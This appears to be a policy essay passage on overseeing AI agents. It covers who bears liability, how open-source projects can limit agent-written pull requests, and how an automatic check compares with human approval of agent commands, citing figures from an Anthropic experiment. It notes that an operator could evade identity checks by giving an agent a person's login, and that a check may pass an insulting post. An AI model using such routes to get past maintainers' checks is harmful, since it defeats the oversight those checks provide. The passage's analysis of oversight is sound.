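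A company that hosts agents could bear some of the risk instead. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. A hosting company often meets both criteria, since it can suspend an agent and usually has more money than its customers. But when a hobbyist runs a downloaded model at home, there is no hosting company to share the risk.

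An operator could still bypass the combination by giving the agent a person's login. As with agent identifiers, GitHub could prevent this only by checking people too, for example by asking every newcomer for a credential or an existing member's approval. Such checks seem justified only for projects where a bad patch could do a lot of damage.

With less effort, and without depending on GitHub or the courts, small projects could limit newcomers to three open pull requests, require a sign-off that promises review, and question a random sample of signers about their code. The limit reduces the number of patches that maintainers have to consider, and the questions make it riskier to promise review falsely. A patient attacker could still pass by learning the code well enough to explain it.

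Automatic checks can catch some of the errors that tired people miss. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed. Using both would therefore have stopped 943, so a person adds little to the check for commands like these.

Deterring unsupervised deployment may conflict with preventing harm. An automatic check lets agents do more without supervision, but it may also make them safer. However, the check can't be held accountable for their work, and it may approve an insulting blog post that breaks no security rule.

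People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks them to approve something bigger. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents, but only 3% of its requests to run individual commands. An agent could therefore leave routine commands to an automatic check and ask its operator only about plans, large payments and messages to strangers.
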